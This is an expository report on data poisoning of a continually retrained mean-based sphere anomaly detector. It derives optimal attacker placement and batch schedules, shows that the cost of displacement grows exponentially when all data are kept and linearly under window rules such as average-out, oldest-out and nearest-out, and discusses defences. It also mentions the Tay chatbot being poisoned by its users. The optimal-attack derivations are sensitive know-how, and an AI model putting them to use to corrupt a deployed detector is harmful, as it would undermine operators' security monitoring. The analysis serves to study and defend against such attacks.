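# Poisoning a statistical estimate over repeated retraining: optimal attacks, how displacement grows with budget, and defences

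## An estimate that is recomputed as new data arrive

Data poisoning is the manipulation of a learning system through its training data. In one simple version, the target is an average that the system recomputes as new data arrive. An attacker who can add data pulls the average a little towards a place he chooses, waits for the system to recompute it, and pulls again. In 2005 and 2006, researchers at Berkeley gave the first answers to how far he can move the average and how many data points he needs. Both depend heavily on details that seem minor, such as whether the system ever discards old data.

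### Why systems retrain

Data in computer security change for ordinary reasons, which violates the common statistical assumption that future data will look like past data. Kloft and Laskov (2010) point out in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* that network traffic at noon differs from traffic at midnight, and that the commands programs send to an operating system depend on which programs are running. A detector with a fixed model of normal behaviour would soon raise alarms about harmless changes, so operators update the model, in the extreme case after every data point.

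Retraining also gives an attacker a way to influence the estimate. New data usually enter training unchecked, and many come from strangers. For example, a web server logs the requests that outsiders send it, so if those logs are used for retraining, outsiders supply part of the training set. Kloft and Laskov describe this in terms of file permissions. The attacker has no "write" permission, so he cannot change the data already stored, but he has "append" permission, so he can add to them by sending new data. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) had already noted in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that a continuously trained system changes by design, which gives an adversary a chance to shape the change, and that such a gradual attack may be hard to notice.

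The same channel exists outside network security. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning research, mentions Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was supposed to learn language from its users and learned offensive statements from them instead. Tay was far more complicated than an average, so the formulas for averages do not apply to it directly, but it also learned from data that an attacker could supply.

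### A virus detector at Berkeley

The mathematical problem grew out of an e-mail virus detector that Blaine Nelson and four colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had built by 2005. The detector monitored outgoing mail, on the theory that an infected machine sends mail unlike its owner's. It turned each message into seven numbers, which recorded features such as how often the machine was sending mail and whether there was a binary attachment. A first stage, trained only on normal mail, flagged unusual messages, and a second stage compared these with the user's earlier mail and with known viruses. In tests against six viruses, the two stages together classified about 99% of messages correctly.

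Nelson (2010), in his doctoral dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, recalls with some discomfort that the team behind this system had never considered that malicious data might contaminate the training set. That oversight led to his 2005 master's thesis, in which he studied a much simpler detector, a sphere around the mean of the data. He chose it because he could analyse it exactly, and he hoped the analysis would extend to the more elaborate method in the virus detector. Five years later, nobody had extended it. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, give the same account of the problem's origin and credit the first analysis to the thesis and a 2006 paper by Nelson and Joseph.

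### The sphere detector and its acceptance rule

Each observation is a list of numbers, and so a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Training consists of taking the mean of the $n$ points in the training set:

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

The sphere detector accepts a new point $x$ as normal if its distance $\lVert x - c\rVert$ from the mean $c$ is at most a fixed radius $R$, and rejects it as an anomaly otherwise. Retraining changes only the centre $c$.

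The operator chooses the radius. A smaller sphere rejects more honest points, which are those that come from the ordinary source and not from the attacker. The false alarm rate, $\alpha$, is the fraction of honest points rejected. In one of their simulations, Kloft and Laskov set the radius so that this rate would be at most one in a thousand.

Although this method is crude, people have used such detectors for network intrusions, wireless sensor networks and jet engine vibration. They often transform the data first with a kernel, so that a sphere in the transformed space can represent an irregular region in the original one. Barreno and colleagues, like Nelson, chose the sphere because it allows an exact answer, and they said they did not consider it the state of the art.

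A single distant point can move a plain mean arbitrarily far. Robust estimators such as the median limit the error when a small fraction of the data is arbitrary. The sphere detector uses a simpler protection, training only on points that the current sphere accepts and discarding the rest. Barreno and colleagues say that such a classifier "bootstraps itself". Under this rule, a point outside the sphere has no effect, so every poisoned point (a point that the attacker adds so that training on it moves the estimate) must lie within one radius of the current mean.

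This protection is circular, though, because the system uses its current estimate to vet the data for its next one. An error in the mean therefore also affects the test that is supposed to keep errors out.

### Measuring an attack

In each round of retraining, new points arrive, the system accepts those that fall inside the sphere, and it recomputes the mean. An attack lasts $T$ rounds and uses a total of $M$ poisoned points, called the attack budget. When the attack begins, the estimate is based on $n$ points. The attacker's share, $\nu$, is the fraction of points arriving during the attack that are poisoned. The Berkeley analysis assumed $\nu = 1$, meaning that every point arriving after the start is the attacker's. Nelson later called that assumption unrealistic, and Kloft and Laskov went on to study smaller shares.

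The attacker's success is the displacement, $D$. If $c_0$ is the mean at the start, $c_i$ the mean after $i$ steps, and $a$ an arrow of length one pointing from $c_0$ towards the attacker's target, then

$$D_i = \frac{(c_i - c_0)\cdot a}{R}$$

The displacement $D$ is the distance the mean has moved in the attacker's chosen direction, measured in units of the sphere's radius $R$. Movement perpendicular to that direction doesn't count. If the target lies three radii from the original centre, the attacker needs a displacement of 2 before the detector accepts it, because the sphere already extends one radius from its centre. In general, a target at distance $(D+1)R$ requires a displacement of $D$.

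The same physical distance spans more radii of a tight sphere than of a loose one, so Barreno and colleagues conclude that a detector with a tightly fitted sphere is harder to subvert. However, a tighter sphere also causes more false alarms.

### The attacker

The attacker in these analyses can add points but cannot alter or delete existing ones. He knows the algorithm and its current state, so he always knows the sphere's exact centre and boundary. He wants the detector to accept as normal one particular point outside the sphere, such as a packet that carries out an intrusion.

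This assumes that the attacker knows a lot. Part of the justification is Kerckhoffs' principle (1883), a general rule of computer security that a system's safety should not depend on keeping its workings secret. That is a good enough reason to assume the attacker knows the algorithm. It is less clear that the principle applies to the current mean, which depends on data the attacker may never have seen. Kloft and Laskov have a more practical argument for the mean. The model of normality summarises ordinary traffic, so anyone who can listen to traffic at the same application can collect roughly the data on which the detector trains and compute roughly the same mean. This argument seems convincing for network monitoring but weaker for a system whose honest data are private.

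*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) prefers overestimating the attacker to underestimating him, and describes this as common practice in security research. A limit on what an all-knowing attacker can achieve also applies to a less informed one with the same access. But if the all-knowing attacker succeeds easily, a real one may still struggle. Nelson warns that studying an omnipotent adversary reveals little about realistic ones and can make the outlook seem bleaker than it needs to be. Cinà and colleagues similarly say that white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, do not always represent practical cases but allow a worst-case analysis and are useful for testing defences.

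*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) still assumes a strong adversary who knows the current state of the model and the dataset. The restriction to adding data has also lasted. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) treats an attacker who influences only the data stream as more realistic than one who edits a model's parameters directly.

### Where the attack sits among others

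Barreno and colleagues published their analysis of the sphere in 2006, along with a three-axis classification of attacks on learning systems. Later work widely adopted this classification.

| Axis | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Causative: the attacker changes what the system learns, through its training data | Exploratory: he leaves training alone and looks for existing mistakes, by probing the system or analysing it offline |
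| Specificity | Targeted: he cares about one point or a small set of points | Indiscriminate: any point from a broad class will do |
| Security violation | Integrity: harmful points pass as normal | Availability: the system makes so many errors that it becomes unusable |

Dragging a sphere towards a chosen point is a causative, targeted integrity attack. Barreno and colleagues illustrated the neighbouring categories in 2010 with spam filters. A spammer who misspells sales words to get past an already trained filter is making an exploratory integrity attack. If he trains the filter to block ordinary mail, so that its owner loses messages or switches it off, he is making a causative availability attack. In the spam attack most similar to the sphere attack, the spammer rearranges the words of a future advertisement into an innocent message and sends that first. A filter that only counts single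 words treats the two messages as identical, so retraining on the innocent one makes it more likely to let the advertisement through.

Later schemes have more categories, but the additions don't change how the sphere attack is classified. Cinà and colleagues add privacy violations. Vassilev (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, presents the current taxonomy of NIST, the American standards agency, and Vassilev's slides list both privacy and the misuse of generative systems.

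Because the attack has a single target, the attacker gains only by pushing the mean along the straight line from the centre to that target. This reduces a problem that may have hundreds of dimensions to one about positions on a line.

### One round, with numbers

Suppose the centre is at 0 on that line, the radius is 1, and the target lies to the right. The training set contains 1,000 honest points. We can assume without loss of generality that they all lie exactly at the centre, because only their mean enters the calculation. The attacker may add one batch of points before the system retrains.

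He should put every one of them at position 1, where the line crosses the surface of the sphere. Any point further out fails the acceptance rule, and any accepted point elsewhere, whether nearer the centre or off to one side, adds less than a full radius in the direction he wants. With 1,000 poisoned points at the edge the new mean is

$$\frac{1000\cdot 0 + 1000\cdot 1}{2000} = 0.5$$

The attacker has doubled the size of the training set and moved the mean by half a radius. For a batch of $m$ points the displacement is

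$$D = \frac{m}{n+m}$$

which is below 1 however large $m$ becomes. A batch of 9,000 points moves the mean 0.9 radii and a batch of 99,000 moves it 0.99, so the extra 90,000 points buy less than a tenth of a radius. The honest points never leave the average, and they always hold it back a little.

One enormous batch therefore cannot get the detector to accept a target two radii or more from the original centre. The honest points at the start affect how far the mean can move. The simplest model of Barreno and colleagues has none, so a single poisoned point moves the mean by a full radius, which they acknowledge as a deficiency of that model. Even in that model, a larger first batch moves the mean no further.

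But the system will retrain again, and the sphere travels with its centre. After the batch of 1,000 the mean is at 0.5 and the edge at 1.5, so the detector now accepts points that it would have rejected a round earlier. If the attacker places a second batch of 1,000 at the new edge, the mean moves to

$$\frac{2000\cdot 0.5 + 1000\cdot 1.5}{3000} \approx 0.83$$

whereas the same 2,000 points in a single batch would have brought it only to about 0.67. Patience pays, at least at first. Against this, the poisoned points from the first round are still in the training set at position 1, and as the mean moves on they become ballast, just like the honest points. If the system keeps everything, each new point also counts for less than the one before, and the cost of distance turns out to grow exponentially. Can an attacker who is willing to wait move the mean as far as he likes, and what would he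 have to pay for each further radius?

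## When every past point is kept, the cost grows exponentially (2005–2006)

An attacker who is willing to wait can move the mean as far as he likes, but each further radius takes about 2.7 times as many points as the one before. This result comes from Nelson's thesis and his paper with Joseph. Barreno and colleagues published the main formulas in 2006 and referred readers to the thesis for details. The result assumes that the detector keeps every point it has ever accepted and that every point arriving after the start comes from the attacker.

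### Why every poisoned point belongs at the edge

For a single batch, the best position is where the line from the mean to the target crosses the surface of the sphere. This has to be checked again for many rounds, because a point that moves the mean less now might conceivably leave the attacker better placed later.

Suppose that before round $i$ the training set holds $M_{i-1}$ points with mean $c_{i-1}$. The attacker adds $m_i$ more, which brings the total to $M_i = M_{i-1} + m_i$. Every accepted point lies at $c_{i-1} + b$ for some offset $b$ no longer than $R$. If $\bar b$ is the average offset of the batch, the new mean is

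$$c_i = \frac{M_{i-1}\,c_{i-1} + m_i\,(c_{i-1} + \bar b)}{M_i} = c_{i-1} + \frac{m_i}{M_i}\,\bar b$$

Only the component of $\bar b$ along the attack direction $a$ counts towards the displacement. This component is at most $R$, and it equals $R$ only if every point in the batch is at $c_{i-1} + Ra$, where the line meets the sphere.

The factor $m_i/M_i$ depends on how many points there are, not where they lie. Where the attacker places points in this round therefore doesn't affect how far a later round can push, so the attacker loses nothing by taking the largest push available every time. Kloft and Laskov note that this greedy strategy, which maximizes each round's move without looking ahead, is also optimal over the whole attack for this detector.

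A greedy strategy works for choosing where to place the points, but not for choosing how many to add in each round. An attacker who maximised the first round's displacement would use his whole budget in that round, and because the average already includes honest data, it would always move less than one radius.

If the detector first transforms its data with a kernel, the ideal point is a location in the transformed space, and there may be no real input, such as a network packet, that maps to it. Kloft and Laskov report that an attacker can still construct inputs close enough for the attack to succeed, though this increases the number of points needed by a moderate constant factor.

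### What one round adds

With the whole batch at the edge, round $i$ moves the mean by

$$\frac{m_i}{M_i} = 1 - \frac{M_{i-1}}{M_i}$$

radii, and the displacement after $T$ rounds is the sum of these moves.

The formulas in Barreno and colleagues begin with the case in which the detector has a centre and a radius but no data behind them. The first round then moves the mean by a full radius however many points it contains, so the attacker sends only one. Setting $M_1 = 1$ and writing $M_T = M$ for the whole budget, the sum becomes

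$$D = T - \sum_{i=2}^{T} \frac{M_{i-1}}{M_i}$$

The attacker wants each of these ratios to be small, but he can't shrink them independently, because the total after round 2, $M_2$, is both the denominator of $M_1/M_2$ and the numerator of $M_2/M_3$. A bigger second batch makes the second move longer but the third one shorter, since by round 3 the points from round 2 are part of the old data that the new points have to outweigh.

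With nine points and three rounds, the total starts at 1 and ends at 9, so the attacker chooses only the total after the second round. A total of 2 gives ratios of 1/2 and 2/9 and a displacement of 2.28 radii. A total of 6 gives ratios of 1/6 and 6/9 and a displacement of 2.17 radii. The best total is 3, which makes both ratios 1/3 and moves the mean 2.33 radii.

### Why the total should grow by a constant factor

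Three is the geometric mean of 1 and 9, the square root of their product. The general case follows from the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, because the ordinary average of positive numbers is never below their geometric mean and equals it only when all the numbers are equal.

The attacker has $T-1$ ratios to choose. When he multiplies them together, everything in the middle cancels:

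$$\frac{M_1}{M_2}\cdot\frac{M_2}{M_3}\cdots\frac{M_{T-1}}{M_T} = \frac{M_1}{M_T} = \frac{1}{M}$$

The product is therefore $1/M$ whatever schedule he picks, and the geometric mean of the ratios is $M^{-1/(T-1)}$. Their sum cannot fall below $T-1$ times that number, so

$$D \le T - (T-1)\,M^{-1/(T-1)}$$

Equality holds only when all the ratios are equal, so the best schedule multiplies the total by the same factor, $M^{1/(T-1)}$, in every round. After the first round, every batch moves the mean the same distance toward the attacker's target, but the batches grow exponentially.

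More rounds help him, but only up to a point. Write $k$ for $T-1$. The bound is then $1 + k\,(1 - e^{-(\ln M)/k})$. Since $1 - e^{-x}$ is never larger than $x$, the second term never exceeds $\ln M$, and it approaches $\ln M$ as $k$ grows. However long the attack lasts,

$$D \le 1 + \ln M$$

This is the logarithmic law. To find the price of a given displacement, one solves for the budget instead:

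$$M \ge \left(\frac{T-1}{T-D}\right)^{T-1}$$

As the number of rounds grows, the right-hand side falls towards $e^{D-1}$. The inequality makes sense only for $D < T$. For example, an attacker with three rounds cannot move the mean three radii with any budget, because every batch after the first moves it less than one radius.

With four rounds, the attacker can move the mean three radii using 27 points. He adds them in batches of 1, 2, 6 and 18, which bring the total to 1, 3, 9 and then 27. The mean moves one radius in the first round and two thirds of a radius in each of the other three. With five rounds he needs only 16 points, and the total doubles each round after the first. The bound is 9.6 points for ten rounds and $e^2$, or about 7.4, for an unlimited number of rounds.

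Those last two figures are unattainable, because points come whole. The ideal ten-round schedule multiplies the total by 9/7 in each round, which would take it from 1 to 1.29, and nobody can send 0.29 of a point. The true minimum is 11 points. Ten of them, sent one per round, move the mean 2.93 radii, and the eleventh brings it to 3.02. (Ten rounds are still enough for the eleven points if the last two arrive together, which gives 3.01.)

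### One point at a time, and a stack of blocks

With no limit on time, the best whole-number schedule is one point per round. Suppose a batch of $m$ points arrives when the total is $K$. It moves the mean $m/(K+m)$ radii. If the attacker sends the same points singly, with a retraining after each, they move it

$$\frac{1}{K+1} + \frac{1}{K+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{K+m}$$

This sum has $m$ terms, none of them smaller than $1/(K+m)$, so splitting a batch never hurts. Splitting every batch in this way leaves the harmonic sum

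$$D = 1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1M$$

For large $M$ the displacement is about $\ln M + 0.58$ radii, against the bound of $\ln M + 1$. Because the number of points needed grows exponentially with displacement, this shortfall of 0.42 radii means that the attacker needs about one and a half times as many points as the bound gives. For ten radii the bound is 8,103 points, and an attacker who sends them one at a time needs 12,367.

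In an old mechanics problem, the same sum gives the maximum distance that a stack of identical blocks, one per level, can extend past the edge of a table. Nelson showed that dividing a budget of poisoned points among rounds is a problem of this kind.

The link is easiest to see by building the stack from the top down. The top block can stick out until its centre is directly above the edge of its support, an overhang of half a block. The second block goes underneath, with its edge below that centre. Its own centre is half a block further back, so the pair's centre of mass moves back by half of that distance. The third block goes with its edge under the new centre of mass and moves it back by a third of half a block, and so on. If half a block is the radius $R$, the pile's centre of mass behaves exactly like the mean of the data. Each new block is a poisoned point one radius away from the current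 mean, and the overhang is the displacement.

Reaching one full block length past the edge takes 4 blocks, two lengths take 31, three take 227, four take 1,674 and five take 12,367. An attacker needs the same budgets to move two, four, six, eight and ten radii. The overhang has no limit, which usually surprises people new to the puzzle, but the growth of the counts matters more to the operator of a detector, since every two additional radii multiply the attacker's budget by roughly seven.

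In Nelson's version, the blocks all have length $2R$ but may differ in mass. Each block represents one round, and its mass is the size of that round's batch. He also put a weight on the outer tip of the top block to represent the honest points already in the training set when the attack begins. This weight keeps the centre of mass near the tip, just as the honest points keep the mean near its starting place.

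### With honest points already in the average

Without honest data, the bound gives an operator no useful information about targets less than one radius outside the sphere. Barreno and colleagues fixed this by assuming $n$ honest points at the start.

The proof hardly changes. The training set now holds $n + M_i$ points after round $i$, and the first round is no longer special, so there are $T$ ratios instead of $T-1$. Their product is $n/(n+M)$, and the same inequality yields

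$$D \le T\left[1 - \left(\frac{n}{n+M}\right)^{1/T}\right] \le \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{M}{n}\right)$$

The best schedule again multiplies the size of the training set by a constant factor per round. Nelson states the condition as a chain of equal ratios, which makes the size after each round the geometric mean of the sizes before and after it. For the budget, the result is

$$M \ge n\left[\left(1 - \frac{D}{T}\right)^{-T} - 1\right] \ge n\left(e^{D} - 1\right)$$

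With 1,000 honest points, even moving the mean by a tenth of a radius now takes at least 106 poisoned points, whereas a single point used to be enough to move it a whole radius.

Kloft and Laskov later derived the same logarithm with a shorter proof. They assumed one point per round, so the displacement is $\frac{1}{n+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n+M}$, the difference between two harmonic sums. A harmonic sum exceeds the logarithm of its length by an amount that shrinks as the sum gets longer, so this difference is at most $\ln(n+M) - \ln n = \ln(1 + M/n)$. The proof does not cover an attacker who has more points than rounds and must decide how to divide them, but the bound still holds for him because splitting a batch never reduces the displacement.

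Splitting the poisoned points into more batches moves the mean further. Suppose an attacker adds 1,000 poisoned points to 1,000 honest ones. Adding them in one batch moves the mean 0.50 radii. With two batches, the training set should grow by a factor of $\sqrt 2$ each time, so the best split is 414 and then 586, which moves the mean 0.586 radii. Ten optimally sized batches would move it 0.670 radii, and adding the points one at a time would move it 0.693, which is practically equal to the limit of $\ln 2$.

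The exact batch sizes matter less than the number of rounds. Two equal batches of 500 would move the mean 0.583 radii, almost as much as the optimal pair. The two batches of 1,000 in the earlier example moved it 0.83 radii, and dividing those 2,000 points optimally (732, then 1,268) raises this only to 0.845. Sending the same points one at a time moves the mean 1.10 radii, which is enough for a target two radii from the original centre.

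### The price of distance and of haste

With $n = 1{,}000$, the logarithmic law puts the minimum budget at 1,718 points for a displacement of one radius, 6,389 for two and 19,086 for three. The second radius alone takes 4,671 points and the third 12,697. These bounds are nearly exact, unlike those for a detector with no initial data. An attacker who sends points one at a time needs 1,720 to reach one radius, because fractions of a point hardly matter once the average includes a thousand honest points.

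The attacker needs more points if the system retrains only a few times during the attack. The table shows the minimum number needed against 1,000 honest points, calculated from the bound for $T$ rounds and rounded to whole points.

| Rounds available | One radius | Two radii | Three radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,160 | 15,000 | 255,000 |
| 10 | 1,868 | 8,313 | 34,401 |
| 100 | 1,732 | 6,540 | 20,029 |
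| No limit | 1,718 | 6,389 | 19,086 |

When the target is nearby, spreading the attack over more nights soon stops saving many points. Suppose the system retrains every night. An attacker who wants a displacement of one radius and sends one point a night will need nearly five years, but he can finish in ten nights with only about 9% more points than the theoretical minimum. For three radii, a ten-night attack needs 80% more points than the minimum, and a four-night attack needs more than thirteen times the minimum. Retraining less often therefore increases the number of points an attacker needs mainly for distant targets. Kloft and Laskov, citing Nelson and Joseph, note that limiting the number of updates does not remove the exponential growth.

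The radius gives the operator more influence than the number of honest points, because it enters the exponent. Consider a target three radii from the original centre, which requires a displacement of 2 and so 6,389 poisoned points. If the operator halves the radius, the same target is six of the new radii away and requires a displacement of 5, which takes 147,413 points, 23 times as many. Halving the radius also raises the number of false alarms, which the formula does not include. Doubling the number of honest points, $n$, only doubles the number of poisoned points required. Still, a detector with few honest points is far easier to poison than one with many. Fewer than twenty poisoned points can move a mean of ten honest points by one radius, whereas moving a mean of a million requires at least 1.7 million.

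Two of the defences that Barreno and colleagues proposed in 2006 can be analysed in the same way, although they called that part of their work speculative. One was to give the learner prior knowledge, for instance a reasonable guess at the mean. In the simplest version, a guess with the weight of $k$ observations acts like $k$ more honest points at the start, so the number of attack points needed rises in proportion. The other was to place the boundary partly at random, so that an attacker with imperfect feedback cannot tell when he has moved it far enough. If he has to overshoot by half a radius to be safe, he needs roughly 1.6 times as many points for a distant target. Both defences have drawbacks, because a learner with strong prior knowledge adapts less to its data and a random boundary makes more mistakes on ordinary points.

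### What the model leaves out

Nelson wrote that the bound shows a mean of this kind is hard to poison as it accumulates data, but that the accumulation also makes the detector slow to follow ordinary changes. The proof doesn't depend on who sends the points or why. If honest traffic shifts by one radius for some harmless reason, a detector with 100,000 stored points needs at least 171,828 new ones before its mean has moved that far, and the requirement keeps rising as it stores more. Because the same property makes the detector both secure and slow, an operator who retrains to keep up with change would probably not want it.

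The fixed radius is another simplification. Kloft and Laskov defend it on the grounds that operators usually set the threshold by hand after looking at the alarms. They add that an automatically updated radius would need complicated rules and would give an attacker something else to poison. The bound would also no longer describe distance if the radius changed. In ordinary units, each round moves the mean by the current radius times the batch's share of the data. Displacement grows logarithmically because that share shrinks while the radius stays the same. If poisoned points at the edge could also enlarge the sphere, later moves would not have to shrink, and an attacker might need far fewer points to move the mean a given distance.

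By contrast, the assumption that all new data come from the attacker overstates what most attackers could do. In a working system, honest points usually keep arriving and tend to pull the mean back towards its old position. With a constant stream of honest data, the average displacement can even have an upper limit, however long the attack lasts.

The exponential result assumes unlimited memory, which favours the defender. Kloft and Laskov call the result "surprisingly optimistic" and object that remembering everything defeats the purpose of learning online. The proof requires a training set that only grows, so that each new point has a smaller share in the mean than the one before. Once the detector discards an old point for every new one, that share stops shrinking, and the number of points an attacker needs grows only linearly with the distance the mean must move.

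## When old points are discarded, the cost grows linearly (2010–2012)

In *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how many points an attacker must inject to shift the centre of a detector that drops an old point for each new one. Each further shift of one radius takes about as many points as the first, and that number depends on which old point the detector drops.

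### Why detectors discard old data

The two researchers recorded the 145,069 requests that reached a web server at the German research institute Fraunhofer FIRST over ten days. Suppose a detector had kept them all and the site's traffic then changed permanently. After another hundred days at the same rate, the mean would still be short of the new traffic by 9% of the distance between old and new, even if the sphere accepted every new request.

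A detector can compute the next mean from the current mean, the number of past points and the new point. The mean can therefore reflect a million past points without the detector storing any of them, so operators don't need to drop old points from the mean to save storage.

A window fixes the number of points at $n$. For every point $x$ that the detector accepts, it removes an older point $x_{\text{old}}$, and the mean becomes

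$$c_{\text{new}} = c + \frac{1}{n}\,(x - x_{\text{old}})$$

The attacker still chooses $x$, but the size of the move now also depends on which point leaves. Kloft and Laskov consider four rules.

| Rule | What leaves the window |
|---|---|
| Average-out | An imaginary point at the current mean |
| Random-out | Any point, at random |
| Oldest-out | The point that arrived first |
| Nearest-out | The point closest to the new one |

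Oldest-out is the ordinary sliding window. Average-out removes no individual data point, and it needs the least memory of the rules because the detector stores only the mean. Each average-out update gives the new point a weight of $1/n$ and multiplies the weight of everything older by $1 - 1/n$, so old data fade gradually.

To compare the rules, they used an approach that Laskov and Kloft had already tried on the same detector in *A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning* (2009). The approach is to specify the learner and the attacker's constraints, compute the best attack, and derive a limit on what it can achieve. For now the constraints are the same as in the Berkeley analysis, so the attacker supplies every new point.

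### One radius per window

With average-out, the best position for a poisoned point is again the edge of the sphere, at $x = c + Ra$. The departing point is at $c$, so

$$c_{\text{new}} = c + \frac{1}{n}\,(c + Ra - c) = c + \frac{R}{n}\,a$$

Each poisoned point moves the mean by $1/n$ of a radius, however many came before it. After $i$ of them the displacement is

$$D = \frac{i}{n}$$

As with the detector that keeps every point, the size of the next step doesn't depend on where earlier points lie, so the greedy attack is also the best overall. With $n = 1{,}000$, moving the mean three radii takes 3,000 poisoned points, whereas under the logarithmic law it would take at least 19,086.

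The weight that the original honest data still carry helps explain the gap. In both detectors, it has fallen to about 5% by the time the mean has moved three radii in small steps. If the detector keeps every point, the attacker can get there only by outnumbering the honest points 19 to 1. With a window, he doesn't need to outnumber them, because each point he adds also makes the detector discard some of their weight.

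For nearby targets the difference almost disappears. A tenth of a radius takes 100 points with average-out and 106 without any discarding.

Random-out gives the same result on average. The discarded point is equally likely to be any of the $n$ points in the window, so its expected position is the current mean, and Kloft and Laskov obtain an expected displacement of $i/n$. In an actual attack the steps would be uneven, because the mean moves further when an honest point far behind it is discarded than when a recent poisoned point is.

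Some detectors give new points extra weight. This speeds up the attack by a constant factor, but the growth is still linear. If new points count double, for example, the attacker needs half as many. Kloft and Laskov conclude that a detector of this kind "cannot be considered secure" against an attacker who supplies all the new data.

### The ordinary sliding window is up to twice as fast

These papers contain no separate theorem for oldest-out. In their technical report, Kloft and Laskov call its update essentially equivalent to that of average-out, because in both cases the attacker cannot influence which point is removed, and they say that the pessimistic result still holds. The number of attack points needed does grow linearly with the displacement, but the rate differs between the two rules. The calculation below is this report's own.

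Suppose the window spans $m$ rounds. In each round the detector replaces the oldest $n/m$ points with a new batch, and the attacker places the whole batch at the edge of the current sphere. If we measure positions in radii from the starting mean, the batch that arrives in round $t$ lies at $D_{t-1} + 1$. After $m$ rounds no honest points remain, and the mean is the average of the last $m$ batches:

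$$D_t = 1 + \frac{D_{t-1} + D_{t-2} + \dots + D_{t-m}}{m}$$

In the long run the mean settles into a steady advance of $v$ radii per round. The previous mean is then $v$ behind the current one, the one from $m$ rounds ago is $mv$ behind, and their average is $(m+1)v/2$ behind. Substituting this gives $D_t = 1 + D_t - (m+1)v/2$, and so

$$v = \frac{2}{m+1}$$

Over a full window of $m$ rounds, the mean therefore moves $2m/(m+1)$ radii. If the detector replaces the whole window at once ($m = 1$), the mean moves one radius, the same as with average-out. If the detector keeps a week of data and retrains every night, the mean moves a quarter of a radius per night, or 1.75 radii per week. As retraining becomes more frequent, the displacement approaches two radii per window.

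The factor of two comes from where the departing points lie. When the detector retrains often, the poisoned points in the window form a line from one radius ahead of the mean to one radius behind it. Each new point enters at the front as the oldest leaves from the back, so the new point is two radii from the one it replaces. With average-out, the departing point lies at the mean, so the distance is only one radius.

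The first window behaves differently, because the points that leave are still honest ones. Assume that each outgoing batch has its average at the starting mean. In every round, $1/m$ of the window then moves from position 0 to position $D_{t-1} + 1$, which gives

$$D_t = \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)^{t} - 1 \qquad (t \le m)$$

Displacement therefore grows exponentially with the budget at first, the reverse of the logarithmic law. If the detector retrains after every point, the mean has moved about $e - 1 \approx 1.72$ radii by the time the last honest point is discarded.

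The attacker cannot improve on this by placing a point less far ahead than he could. Each mean is the average of the points in the window, and the current mean limits how far ahead he can place the next one, so placing a point further back can only lower later means. The table gives the resulting budgets for $n = 1{,}000$ with retraining after every point.

| Rule | One radius | Three radii | Ten radii |
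|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1,718 | 19,086 | 22,025,466 |
| Average-out | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Oldest-out | 694 | 1,670 | 5,172 |

An operator with a sliding window could roughly halve the attacker's long-run speed by replacing the whole window at once, but the model would then be up to a full window out of date just before each retraining.

### Replacing the nearest point

Nearest-out looks like a better defence. If each new point replaces the old point most similar to it, the two nearly cancel in the average. In radii, a new point $x$ that replaces $x_j$ moves the mean by

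$$\frac{(x - x_j)\cdot a}{nR}$$

which is small if the two are close together. The attack that works against average-out stalls almost immediately. The first poisoned point at the edge replaces some honest point and may move the mean noticeably, but the second lands right next to the first, replaces it, and gains practically nothing. Honest points on the far side of the sphere stay where they are.

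The attacker has to choose which point to replace. The points in the window divide the space into Voronoi cells, and the cell of $x_j$ contains every location closer to $x_j$ than to any other point in the window. A new point anywhere in that cell removes $x_j$. For each cell, the attacker finds the location inside the sphere that lies furthest in his direction from the cell's own point. This is usually a corner of the cell or a place where the cell meets the surface of the sphere. He then uses whichever of these $n$ locations gives the largest gain.

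On a line, this amounts to moving the points forward one at a time. The boundary between two neighbouring cells is the midpoint between their points, so a poisoned point placed just behind the midpoint replaces the rear point and sits almost half the gap ahead of it.

This procedure finds the best single move, but it is unknown whether repeating it gives the best sequence of moves, because each replacement redraws the neighbouring cells and changes what the attacker can do next. Kloft and Laskov found the full sequence too hard to analyse and studied only the greedy attack. An attacker can therefore reach any speed they measured for it, and might exceed that speed with a better sequence.

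They did find one case in which always taking the largest immediate gain would hurt the attacker. As the sphere moves, the cell of a point far behind may end up entirely outside it. No accepted point can then replace that old point, which they call "immune", so it stays in the window permanently and holds the mean back. If a tenth of the window stayed at the starting mean permanently, the other nine tenths could never pull the mean more than nine radii away. If half of it stayed, the limit would be one radius. To prevent this, the attacker in their procedure replaces a point whenever its cell is about to leave the sphere, even if replacing another point would move the mean further at that step.

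### The protection fades in high dimensions

The geometry of the cells is too complicated for an exact formula, so Kloft and Laskov simulated the attack. They drew a window of 100 points from a Gaussian distribution, set the radius to keep the false alarm rate at or below one in a thousand, and picked a random direction. They then added 500 poisoned points and averaged the displacement over 10 runs. They repeated this for data with 2 to 100 dimensions.

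The displacement grew linearly in every case, but the slope depended strongly on the dimension. In low dimensions, nearest-out held the attacker to about the same displacement as a detector that keeps every point, which is at most 1.79 radii after 500 attack points. Average-out would have allowed five radii. The slope rose roughly with the logarithm of the dimension and levelled off once there were as many dimensions as points in the window. It levelled off because the best attack point always lies in the space spanned by the window's points and the attack direction, so further dimensions make no difference.

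The two published accounts differ slightly on how fast the attack on nearest-out becomes in high dimensions. The 2010 conference paper describes it as approaching the speed of the attack on average-out, whereas the 2012 journal article says that nearest-out becomes even less secure than average-out. This is possible even though nearest-out was designed to keep the mean steady. Under average-out, a poisoned point gains exactly one radius over the imaginary point it replaces, but under nearest-out it can gain more, because the point it replaces may lie behind the mean.

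Kloft and Laskov offer a rough explanation for the influence of dimension. Imagine that each cell is a ball of radius $r$ and that the $n$ balls together fill the sphere. In $d$ dimensions volume is proportional to the radius raised to the power $d$, so $n r^d \approx R^d$ and

$$r \approx R\, n^{-1/d}$$

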